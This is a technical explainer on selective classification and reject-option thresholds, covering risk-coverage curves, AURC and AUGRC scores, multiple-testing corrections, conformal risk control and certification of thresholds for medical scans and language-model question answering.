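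The size of the rise is less certain, because the difference between the two error rates has a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 8.7 points. The slice makes up a fifth of the cases, so selective risk rose by a fifth of that difference, or roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points.

With half as many cases and the same error rates, the test would give 17% instead of 2.7%. So a test set of 500 could easily miss a rise of this size, and a result above 5% does not show that the curve is flat.

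The test assumes independent cases, so it would greatly overstate the evidence from the bearing study's overlapping segments. The user must also fix the threshold, or the share to reject, before seeing which predictions are wrong.

### Inspecting many thresholds

Someone who picks the steepest rise in a jagged curve and then tests it will find "significant" rises in curves that are truly flat. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

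The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds inspected. It is valid no matter how strongly the tests depend on each other. For two thresholds the limit is 2.5%, so the 2.7% in the example would no longer be significant. Another option is to look for a rise in half of the test set and test it once on the other half. This avoids the correction but leaves fewer cases for the test.

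The same correction applies to upper limits on selective risk itself. *SIFT* (2026) checks $K$ candidate thresholds and calculates an exact upper limit for each, allowing each limit an error probability of $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$. With one error in 50 accepted cases, the 95% upper limit is 9.1% for one threshold and 15.3% for 20.

The rise on the Indian eye scans is very unlikely to be sampling noise, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. As referral increases from 50% to 70%, the deep ensemble's published error rates imply about 24 errors among the 586 newly referred images and 87 among the 879 it kept. If the images are independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000. Twelve methods and two referral steps make 24 possible comparisons, and correcting for them raises this bound to about 1 in 480.

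### Training the ensemble again

All of these calculations treat the ensemble as fixed. Retraining it with new random seeds gives members that make different mistakes and disagree on different cases, so the curve changes even on the same test set. A test on one ensemble can show that its selective risk rises, but not that selective risk usually rises for ensembles trained this way.

In the example, the rise of 1 point has a standard error of about 0.37 points from the choice of test cases. Suppose retraining adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The combined figure is

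$$\sqrt{0.37^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.62$$

The rise is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. Averaging over several retrained ensembles reduces the variation from training but not the variation from the choice of test cases, because all the ensembles are evaluated on the same cases.

Few researchers measure this variation for ensembles because it requires training so many networks. Retraining a five-member ensemble ten times means training 50. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* reports an error rate of 8.0% on CIFAR-10 for single networks, with a spread of ±0.4 points over three of them. It reports 6.2% for its ensemble of 100 networks but gives no spread.

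Pooling the predictions from different training runs into one curve does not solve the problem. Albzour and Lam warn that the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the average area under the runs' separate curves, because each run has its own confidence scale.

### Three area scores

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. Rank $N$ test cases from most to least certain, and let $R_k$ and $J_k$ be the selective risk and the joint error rate when the system accepts the first $k$. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) are then

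$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,\qquad \text{AUGRC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}J_k$$

Lower values are better for both the AURC and the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues proposed the AUGRC because they think the AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. When $N$ predictions are ranked from most to least certain, an error at rank $t$ adds $\frac1N\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac1k$ to the AURC and $(N-t+1)/N^2$ to the AUGRC. With 1,000 predictions, an error on the most certain one adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only about twice as much to the AUGRC.

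They found a case on CIFAR-10 where this weighting mattered. One method was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better, but had a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 27%. The images behind these confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. A few bad labels can create apparent rises at low coverage, so it is worth checking the images before attributing a rise to the model.

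The choice between AURC and AUGRC often affects which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores on six datasets, averaging the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. A hospital that plans to accept only the most certain tenth of its scans has good reason to weight confident mistakes heavily.

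The AUGRC depends only on accuracy at full coverage, $a$, and on $A$, the area under the ROC curve for telling wrong predictions from right ones:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-A)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

This is half the probability that two randomly drawn predictions are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and the system is more certain about it than about the correct one.

A third score, the rejection ratio in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, compares a system with random rejection and with an oracle that rejects every error first. It assumes that an expert answers every rejected case correctly, so the remaining error is the joint error rate:

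$$\text{rejection ratio}=\frac{\text{area for random rejection}-\text{area for the system}}{\text{area for random rejection}-\text{area for the oracle}}$$

The areas here are AUGRCs, which equal $\frac12(1-a)$ for random rejection and $\frac12(1-a)^2$ for the oracle. Substituting the formula above reduces the ratio to $2A-1$, so the ratio is the ROC area on a different scale.

### Two classifiers with identical scores

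You cannot tell from any of these scores whether selective risk rises. The table shows two invented classifiers. Each makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases, which are split into five groups of 200. All cases in a group have the same uncertainty score.

| Coverage | Accepted errors, classifier 1 | Selective risk, classifier 1 | Accepted errors, classifier 2 | Selective risk, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
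| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 80% | 76 | 9.5% | 92 | 11.5% |
| 60% | 54 | 9.0% | 30 | 5.0% |
| 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 16 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 2 | 1.0% |
| Average | 48 | 6.3% | 48 | 6.3% |

Classifier 1's selective risk falls at every step, while Classifier 2's rises by 1.5 points at the first rejections. The two have the same average selective risk, and both have an average joint error rate of 4.8%, a ROC area of 63% and a rejection ratio of 0.27.

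The match also holds with more than five coverages. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles tied scores by calculating the risk expected if the system accepted the tied cases in random order. With that rule, both classifiers have an AURC of about 5.5% and an AUGRC of about 3.8%. But a hospital that can review a fifth of its scans should clearly prefer classifier 1, and one that can review two-fifths should prefer classifier 2.

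*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that when two risk-coverage curves cross, the better model depends on the operating point, which the AURC cannot capture. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an example in which dropout did well on average across coverages but had a worse rate of missed critical cases at 80% coverage.

Even the full risk-coverage curve doesn't show which errors a system makes. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage while their errors differ in seriousness, for example when one misses tumours and the other raises false alarms.

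Some published areas also cover only part of the curve. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a language-model result that had been reported without its coverage range. It calculated the area over the full curve and again up to 73.7% coverage. For one combination of model and test, the score favoured by the original report did better only over the shorter range. An area that stops at 73.7% coverage leaves out the first 26.3% of predictions to be rejected, where an early rise in the error rate would occur.

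### How accurately a test set measures the area

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what the AURC would be with unlimited data. If $G$ is the share of cases on which the model is no more confident than on a given case, an error on that case has the weight

$$\alpha=-\ln(1-G)$$

The weight averages 1. It is 0.69 at median confidence and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit above that.

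A test set gives only a rough estimate of $G$, which matters most where the weight rises steeply. With a test set of 1,000, Zhou and colleagues' approximation gives a typical error in the weight of about 0.03 for a case at the 50th percentile and about 0.3 for one at the 99th. The usual estimate of the AURC is therefore biased in general, but it converges on the true value as the test set grows. Zhou and colleagues proved that its error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. Going from 100 cases to 10,000 divides $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ by about 7, whereas it divides the typical error of an ordinary average by 10.

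They checked this on image collections and Amazon reviews by splitting large test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and comparing each batch's estimate with the area for the whole set. The usual estimate got steadily closer as batches grew. The approximation that Franc and colleagues had proposed as a training loss tended to be too low, and doubling it tended to make it too high. Larger batches did not reliably help. The approximation can still be useful for training, but it is a poor way to report a model's performance.

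### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot compare a system with an ideal one that has the same accuracy $a$ at full coverage but rejects all its errors before any correct predictions. The ideal selective risk at coverage $c$ is zero up to $c=a$, and $1-a/c$ above that. The gap is the system's selective risk minus this ideal risk, and the average gap over all coverages is called the excess AURC.

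The gap can grow even when selective risk falls. The three-slice ensemble has a gap of zero at full coverage and 10 points at 80%. If its selective risk had fallen to 7% at 80% coverage, the gap would still have grown to 7 points, because the ideal system makes no errors at that coverage.

They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- noise, the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases;
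- approximation error, from a model too simple to match that classifier;
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases;
- statistical error, from a finite test set;
- a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data.

This is meant as an upper limit on the gap, not an exact division of it, but with the approximation term as published, the sum can be smaller than the gap. Suppose 40% of scans show a malignant tumour, these scans can't be distinguished from the others, and a model labels every scan malignant. At 40% coverage or less, the gap is 60 points. Noise contributes 40 points and ranking error contributes none. The paper defines approximation error as the difference between the probability that the model is right and the probability of a malignant tumour. Both are 40%, so this term is also zero, and the sum is smaller than the gap.

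The bound holds if we measure approximation error as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier, because this adds the missing 20 points. But noise and approximation error then add up to the system's entire selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. Adding ranking error counts some mistakes twice, so we cannot use the terms to work out what percentage of a gap comes from ranking. The statistical term also depends on the size of the whole test set rather than the number of accepted cases, so it understates the noise at low coverage.

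The experiments are more informative than the sum because they vary one cause at a time. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, more capable networks came closer to the ideal curve. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, selective accuracy was lower for the images whose labels people disagreed about most. On CIFAR-10, more severe blurring, noise and other image distortions moved the curve further from the ideal.

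## Choosing a threshold when the error rate is not monotone

A threshold can meet a limit on selective risk when a stricter one does not, although people who set thresholds usually assume otherwise. In the three-slice example, the ensemble's selective risk is 9% at full coverage, 10% at 80% coverage and 4% at 50%. With a limit of 9.5%, the system passes if it rejects nothing, fails if it rejects a fifth of the cases, and passes again if it rejects half. An engineer who makes the threshold a little stricter as a precaution can therefore break the limit, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases.

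Suppose the hospital knows these three risks exactly and searches for a threshold that meets the limit.

| Search | Risks checked, in order | Coverage chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten until the system meets the limit | 9% (pass) | 100% |
| Loosen until the system breaks the limit | 4% (pass), 10% (fail) | 50% |
| Halve the interval | 10% (fail), 4% (pass) | 50% |

All three searches end at a threshold that meets the limit, but the last two send half of the scans to doctors unnecessarily. Loosening stops at the first failure. Halving starts in the middle, and if that threshold fails, it never checks a looser threshold.

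A tiny change in the limit can also greatly change the result of a halving search. Suppose the hospital can put the threshold anywhere and errors are spread evenly within each slice. Selective risk then exceeds 9.5% only between about 76% and 89% coverage. With a limit of 9.5%, a search that starts at 50% coverage passes there and at 75%, but fails at 87.5%, where the risk is 9.57%. It then moves to lower coverage and ends near 76%. With a limit of 9.6%, the search passes at 87.5% and ends at full coverage.

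In practice nobody knows the exact risks, so users estimate them from a calibration set of labelled cases kept aside for choosing the threshold. The published procedures combine one of these searches with an allowance for random error in the estimates.

### Halving with corrected bounds

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* is a halving search. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled cases, a target risk and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may be false. The algorithm then works as follows:

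1. Sort the cases by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate the exact upper limit on the selective risk, allowing it an error probability of $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$.
3. If the upper limit is below the target, move halfway towards the loosest threshold still in play. Otherwise, move halfway towards the strictest.
4. After $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ rounds, return the last threshold and its upper limit.

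The search takes ten rounds with 1,000 cases. By the theorem, the true selective risk is within the calculated limit at every threshold the search visits, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds even if the curve is not monotone. Monotonicity matters only for finding the loosest acceptable threshold and ending close to the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the final upper limit can be far from the target if the score is badly skewed, so a user has to check the limit the algorithm returns.

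They tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 calibration images and a $\delta$ of 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the upper limit was 0.99%. Of about 5,000 other images, the system accepted 78.6% and was wrong on 0.92% of those. For targets from 1% to 6%, the upper limit was always within 0.1 percentage points of the target. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same search to decide when to trust a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

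On 1,000 calibration cases from the three-slice example, with a $\delta$ of 5%, the search would stop at just under 60% coverage. The allowance for chance reduces coverage more than the bump in the curve does. Even if full coverage were the only threshold tested, 90 errors in 1,000 cases would put the upper limit on the risk at 10.6%. To certify a limit of 9.5% with a measured risk of 9%, the hospital would need more than 9,000 labelled cases.

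The published proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It applies the upper limit to each threshold as if that threshold were fixed in advance, but the search uses the labels to choose which threshold to try next. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds visited may therefore be too small a correction. A cautious user can fix a list of candidate thresholds beforehand and divide $\delta$ by the length of the list.

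### A separate test for each threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general method. For every candidate threshold, the user tests the hypothesis that its selective risk is above the limit, and certifies the threshold if the p-value is small. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors among the accepted cases if the true risk were exactly at the limit.

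The table gives p-values for the three-slice example with a limit of 9.5%, assuming the measured risks equal the true ones.

| Coverage | Measured selective risk | p-value, 1,000 cases | p-value, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 9% | 0.32 | 0.008 |

With three candidates and a $\delta$ of 5%, the Bonferroni correction gives a cut-off of $\delta/3$, or 0.017. The test certifies only 50% coverage with 1,000 cases, but both 50% and 100% coverage with 20,000. Whatever the shape of the curve, the probability that all certified thresholds meet the limit is at least $1-\delta$, so the user can pick any of them, even after looking at the same data again.

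Bonferroni becomes needlessly conservative when there are hundreds of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds by testing them in an order chosen in advance and stopping at the first failure. It can certify a threshold that violates the limit only if it passes the first such threshold in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses this method to set the length of recommendation lists, starting with short lists that should be safe and lengthening them until the test fails.

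The "loosen until it breaks" search goes from strict to loose thresholds. Even with 20,000 cases, it would stop at 80% coverage and never reach full coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide $\delta$ among them. Starting once at 50% coverage and once at 100%, with $\delta$ split into 2.5% for each, would certify both.

The strictest threshold is also a poor place to start because it accepts too few cases to show that its error rate is within the limit. For a limit of 9.5% and a $\delta$ of 5%, this takes at least 31 accepted cases, even if none of them are errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images in their own ImageNet test.

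### Why conformal risk control needs a monotone loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different kind of guarantee, which limits the average loss on a new case. If the loss on one case is at most $B$ and there are $n$ calibration cases, the rule chooses the loosest setting for which

$$\frac{\text{total calibration loss}+B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The added $B$ treats the new case as if it will have the worst possible loss.

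To see why this works, imagine that the user could add the new case, with its label, to the calibration set. The loosest setting that passes on all $n+1$ cases has an average loss of at most $\alpha$. The new case is no different from the others, so its expected loss is also at most $\alpha$. The actual rule always chooses that setting or a stricter one, so the guarantee holds if a stricter setting never increases the loss.

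The joint error rate meets this condition. With 1,000 calibration cases and a joint limit of 8.5%, the hospital can use the loosest threshold that accepts at most 84 wrong predictions among those cases. Selective risk does not meet the condition, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without it the average loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the limit.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analysed an example that shows how this happens. Suppose the error limit is 10%, the strictest threshold makes no errors, and every other threshold has a true error rate of 15%. Suppose also that chance affects each threshold independently. With 100 calibration cases, each bad threshold has about a 5.5% chance of passing. If there are ten bad thresholds, usually none passes and the rule falls back on the strictest one, so the average error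 rate is about 6%. If there are fifty, at least one nearly always passes, and the average error rate is about 14%. Neighbouring thresholds on a real risk-coverage curve share most of their cases, so real failures should be milder.

One fix is to replace each case's loss at a threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This makes the loss monotone and restores the guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that it works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

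Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, recover monotonicity by letting the system answer with a set of labels. They choose which cases to accept, then enlarge the sets until the average loss on accepted cases meets the limit. This works because adding labels to a set cannot make it miss the true label. The risk still need not be monotone in the acceptance threshold, so they try a grid of thresholds. The method helps little with a two-class diagnosis, because the only larger set is "benign or malignant".

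### Stability in place of monotonicity

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extended the average guarantee to selective classification. He first rewrites the limit on selective risk as a limit on an ordinary average. If the limit is $\alpha$, each case has the loss

$$\ell=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system accepts a wrong prediction}\\ 0 & \text{if it accepts a right one}\\ \alpha & \text{if it abstains}\end{cases}$$

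If each abstention has a loss of $\alpha$, the limit on selective risk, then the average loss at coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ is $\phi R+(1-\phi)\alpha$. This average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when $R$ is. With a limit of 9.5%, the three-slice ensemble has average losses of 0.090, 0.099 and 0.068 as the threshold tightens. The loss is bounded but not monotone, because rejecting an error lowers the loss on that prediction from 1 to $\alpha$, while rejecting a correct answer raises it from 0 to $\alpha$.

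Angelopoulos then replaces monotonicity with stability, which means that removing one case from the data barely changes the result. The definition compares two average losses over the $n$ calibration cases and the new case. For the first, the threshold rule is run on all $n+1$ cases, and the loss is averaged over them. For the second, each case is left out in turn, the rule is run on the rest, and the losses on the left-out cases are averaged. The expected amount by which the second average exceeds the first is $\beta$.

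In use, the rule sets a threshold without using the new case, as in the leave-one-out runs. So if the run on all $n+1$ cases has an expected loss of at most $\alpha-\beta$, the expected loss in use is at most $\alpha$. For monotone losses, the conformal risk control rule has $\beta = 0$, which recovers the standard guarantee.

For selective classification, the rule picks the loosest threshold with an average calibration loss of at most $\alpha$. Angelopoulos proves that

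$$\beta\le\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one case is left out. $K$ tends to be small if the measured risk crosses the limit once and steeply. It can be large if the curve runs along the limit or comes close to it in two separate places.

An early rise in the error rate can cause this problem. Suppose the limit is 9% and the data are the 1,000 cases in the three-slice example, with errors evenly spread within each slice. At full coverage, 90 errors in 1,000 cases just meet the limit. Removing one correct answer from the data raises the error rate to 90/999, slightly above the limit. The rule must then reject about 27% of the cases to meet the limit again, which moves the threshold about 270 places. If a shift that large were typical, the bound on $\beta$ would be 0.49, which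 is useless.

From the bound on $\beta$, Angelopoulos derives a lower limit on selective accuracy of $1-\alpha-\beta$. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that the conversion is less favourable. An excess of $\beta$ in the average loss only limits selective risk to

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta}{\text{coverage}}$$

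because the system concentrates the excess in the cases it accepts. At 20% coverage, an excess of 1 percentage point in the average loss could mean 5 points in selective risk.

Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet with ResNet-152, using the network's highest class probability as the confidence score. He aimed for 90% selective accuracy, used 1,000 calibration images and repeated the experiment on 100 resamples. To estimate $\beta$, he drew artificial data sets from the calibration images and measured the leave-one-out losses on them, which gave a value of 0.006. Selective accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test, with a $\delta$ of 10%, accepted fewer images and gave more variable results.

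He concluded that the uncorrected rule was essentially safe in this example. But the highest class probability usually ranks ImageNet predictions well, so the experiment provides little evidence about a score with an early rise. There is also no proof that the estimate of $\beta$ is reliable with limited data. At 60% coverage, the correction of 0.006 would correspond to one percentage point of selective risk.

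### The price of trying many thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues need no stability assumption. They assume that the user chooses among $m$ thresholds fixed in advance and that the strictest one truly meets the limit. For losses between 0 and 1, the average loss then exceeds the limit by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}$$

With 10,000 calibration cases, this bound is 1.8 percentage points for 100 thresholds and 2.8 for a million, so trying more thresholds raises it only slightly. The number of calibration cases matters much more. With 1,000 cases and 100 thresholds, the bound is 5.6 points. Aldirawi and colleagues also constructed cases in which the rule's excess grows at the same rate as the bound, so a better proof could improve only the constants.

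A user can subtract the excess from the limit in advance, but then the strictest threshold must also meet the reduced limit. Abstaining on everything no longer does, because its loss under Angelopoulos's definition is exactly $\alpha$. The user needs a threshold already known to meet the reduced limit.

Wang and colleagues build their method around such a threshold, which they call the anchor. They certify it on separate data, then use the calibration data to loosen it by at most $h$ places in the ranking. Each extra place raises the chance of accepting the new case by at most $1/(n+1)$, and accepting an error reduces the margin by at most $1-\alpha$, so the margin determines how large $h$ can be. In the three-slice example, an anchor at 50% coverage has a margin of $0.5\times(9.5\%-4\%)$, or 2.75%. With 1,000 calibration cases, this allows about 30 extra places, so coverage could grow from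 50% to 53%.

With a 20% limit on the error rate, one language model went from answering 67.3% of questions at the anchor to 77.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Its error rate among accepted answers rose from 5.4% to 7.8%. The added answers were wrong 23% of the time, but the overall error rate stayed under the limit because it had been so far below 20% at the anchor.

The same work gives a counterexample to an earlier method by some of its authors, which chooses the loosest threshold whose error count, after a small correction, stays within the limit. With 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, that method has an average selective risk of 20.8%, which is a small excess but enough to disprove the exact guarantee.

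### Selective question answering

Language models often give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, so developers want them to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) tests threshold rules on two small models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models gave free-text answers about passages in CoQA and answered multiple-choice medical questions in MedMCQA. For CoQA, the uncertainty scores came from ten sampled answers to each question. One score, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

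Their own rule accepts a threshold only if that threshold and every stricter one pass on the calibration data, with a small correction. This is again the "loosen until it breaks" search, which avoids isolated thresholds that pass by luck. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data.

The table gives results for a limit of 15%, averaged over the two models. Violations are the share of 100 random splits of the data in which the error rate on test questions exceeded 15%.

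| Rule | CoQA: selective risk, coverage, violations | MedMCQA: selective risk, coverage, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest threshold that passes, no correction | 16.4%, 58.6%, 64.0% | 16.7%, 64.3%, 68.5% |
| The earlier method with the counterexample | 14.8%, 49.5%, 25.5% | 14.6%, 62.0%, 19.0% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 14.3%, 46.2%, 12.5% | 13.8%, 58.7%, 8.0% |
| Exact upper limit, 95% confidence | 12.4%, 39.1%, 2.5% | 11.8%, 51.4%, 1.5% |

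Choosing the loosest threshold that happened to pass broke the limit in about two-thirds of the splits. Using the exact upper limit almost never did, but the share of questions answered was about 7 percentage points lower than with Lin and Dong's rule. Lin and Dong also tried replacing each case's loss with its worst loss at any stricter threshold, which left fewer than 20% of the questions answered on either task.

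The published formula for their rule cannot have produced these figures. It requires the number of accepted errors minus 15% of the number of accepted answers to be at most about −0.85 at the chosen threshold and every stricter one. The strictest threshold accepts a single answer, so the difference there is −0.15 at best. The rule would therefore reject every answer unless at least six tied for most certain, which is unlikely with the scores used on MedMCQA. Lin and Dong may have started the search at some minimum number of accepted answers, but they do not mention one.

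### An average guarantee or a high-probability one

Conformal risk control and its extensions limit the average error over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. Learn then Test and Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm are designed to limit the error, with high probability, for the threshold chosen from the user's actual calibration set.

Suppose 100 hospitals each calibrate their own system with a limit of 9.5%, and all accept the same number of scans. An average guarantee allows 50 hospitals to have a selective risk of 5% and the other 50 to have 14%. Under a high-probability guarantee with a $\delta$ of 5%, at most about five hospitals should exceed the limit, but they could exceed it by any amount.

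A company that calibrates thousands of systems and pays for their total errors could reasonably use an average guarantee. A safety case, which is a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, needs the high-probability kind. Its readers want to know about the one threshold in use, and an average over calibration sets that nobody drew doesn't tell them that. Lin and Dong's rule illustrates the difference, since its average risk on CoQA was below the limit although one split in eight exceeded it. (Some of those violations may come from chance in the test questions.)

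The stronger guarantee does not necessarily reduce coverage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two versions of Learn then Test answered more questions than their anchor method in 51 of 60 comparisons. The anchor method's guarantee holds with high probability for the anchor's margin, but only on average over the final calibration data.

### A procedure for safety-critical use

The following steps use three separate sets of labelled data, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* does. The first is for training the model, the second is for exploring, and the third is only for certification.

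1. Fix the error rate, the limit and $\delta$ before anyone sees a curve. If the limit applies to the joint error rate, a simple search is enough. If it applies to selective risk, add a minimum coverage. Dangerous types of error, such as missed tumours, need their own limits, and someone has to measure the errors and delays of the fallback.

2. Plot selective risk against coverage on the exploring data, from full coverage down to the lowest coverage that still has enough cases. Also list the error rate and the number of cases in each slice. A slice with a lower error rate than the cases kept after it marks a rise.

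3. Repeat the plot for each group that matters. For a two-class model, look especially at groups where accuracy is below 50% or many mistakes are confident.

4. Choose the score before the threshold. Compare total uncertainty, the highest average probability and any learned score at the coverages the hospital can afford. If one score has an early rise and another does not, changing the score is better than searching for a threshold on the far side of the rise.

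5. Pick a few candidate thresholds where the curve is well below the limit, and test them once on the certification data with Learn then Test. To cover several groups or types of error at once, use the largest of their p-values for each threshold, so that a threshold passes only if it meets every limit. If none passes, the result is that the system cannot meet the requirement on this evidence. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate* includes "infeasible" among its possible outputs for this reason.

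6. Keep the model, the score and the certified threshold exactly as tested. A stricter threshold needs its own certificate.

The last step prevents the engineer at the start of this section from breaking the limit. Someone who wants an extra margin should add it before certification, for example by lowering the limit from 9.5% to 8%. In the three-slice example, the lower limit would rule out full coverage and lead to the threshold at 50%.

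Certifying a low limit requires a lot of data. To certify a selective risk below 1% with a $\delta$ of 5%, the hospital needs 299 accepted cases with no errors, and with a $\delta$ of 0.1% it needs 688. For a limit of 0.1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, it needs 2,995. Certifying the limit separately for each group requires more data still. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the system accepts half of them, the hospital needs about 12,000 labelled cases to get 299 accepted cases from that group.

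### When conditions change

These guarantees all assume that future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an update to the model breaks this assumption, and the certificate no longer applies. The retinal networks tested on Indian images show how much can change. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate* makes no claim about such changes.

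Aldirawi and colleagues extend their average guarantee to some of them by weighting the calibration cases. If scans from a new machine made up 10% of the calibration set and now make up half of all scans, each one counts five times as much. This requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed and at least some scans from the new machine in the calibration set. It also assumes that similar scans still have the same chance of showing a tumour.

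The certificate also has weaknesses when the population is stable. If experts mislabelled some calibration cases, it limits disagreement with their labels, not true errors. If many scans come from the same few patients, the cases are not independent and the upper limits are too low. The certificate also limits only the average risk over accepted cases, so the risk can be much higher in a group that nobody tested separately.

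The hospital should therefore keep measuring the error rate after certification. This is hard because doctors examine only the rejected scans, so the hospital learns how often the model would have been wrong on those, but not how often it is wrong on the accepted ones. An increase in the share of rejected scans can be a warning, but confident mistakes on unfamiliar images would not raise that share.

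The remedy is to have doctors check a random sample of accepted scans. Suppose they check 100 a month. If the certified system's true selective risk is 4%, they would find nine or more errors in only about 2% of months. If the risk had risen to 12%, they would find that many in more than 80% of months. Nine or more errors in a month would be a good reason to send all scans to doctors until the hospital has labelled new cases, plotted the curve again and certified a threshold on fresh data.
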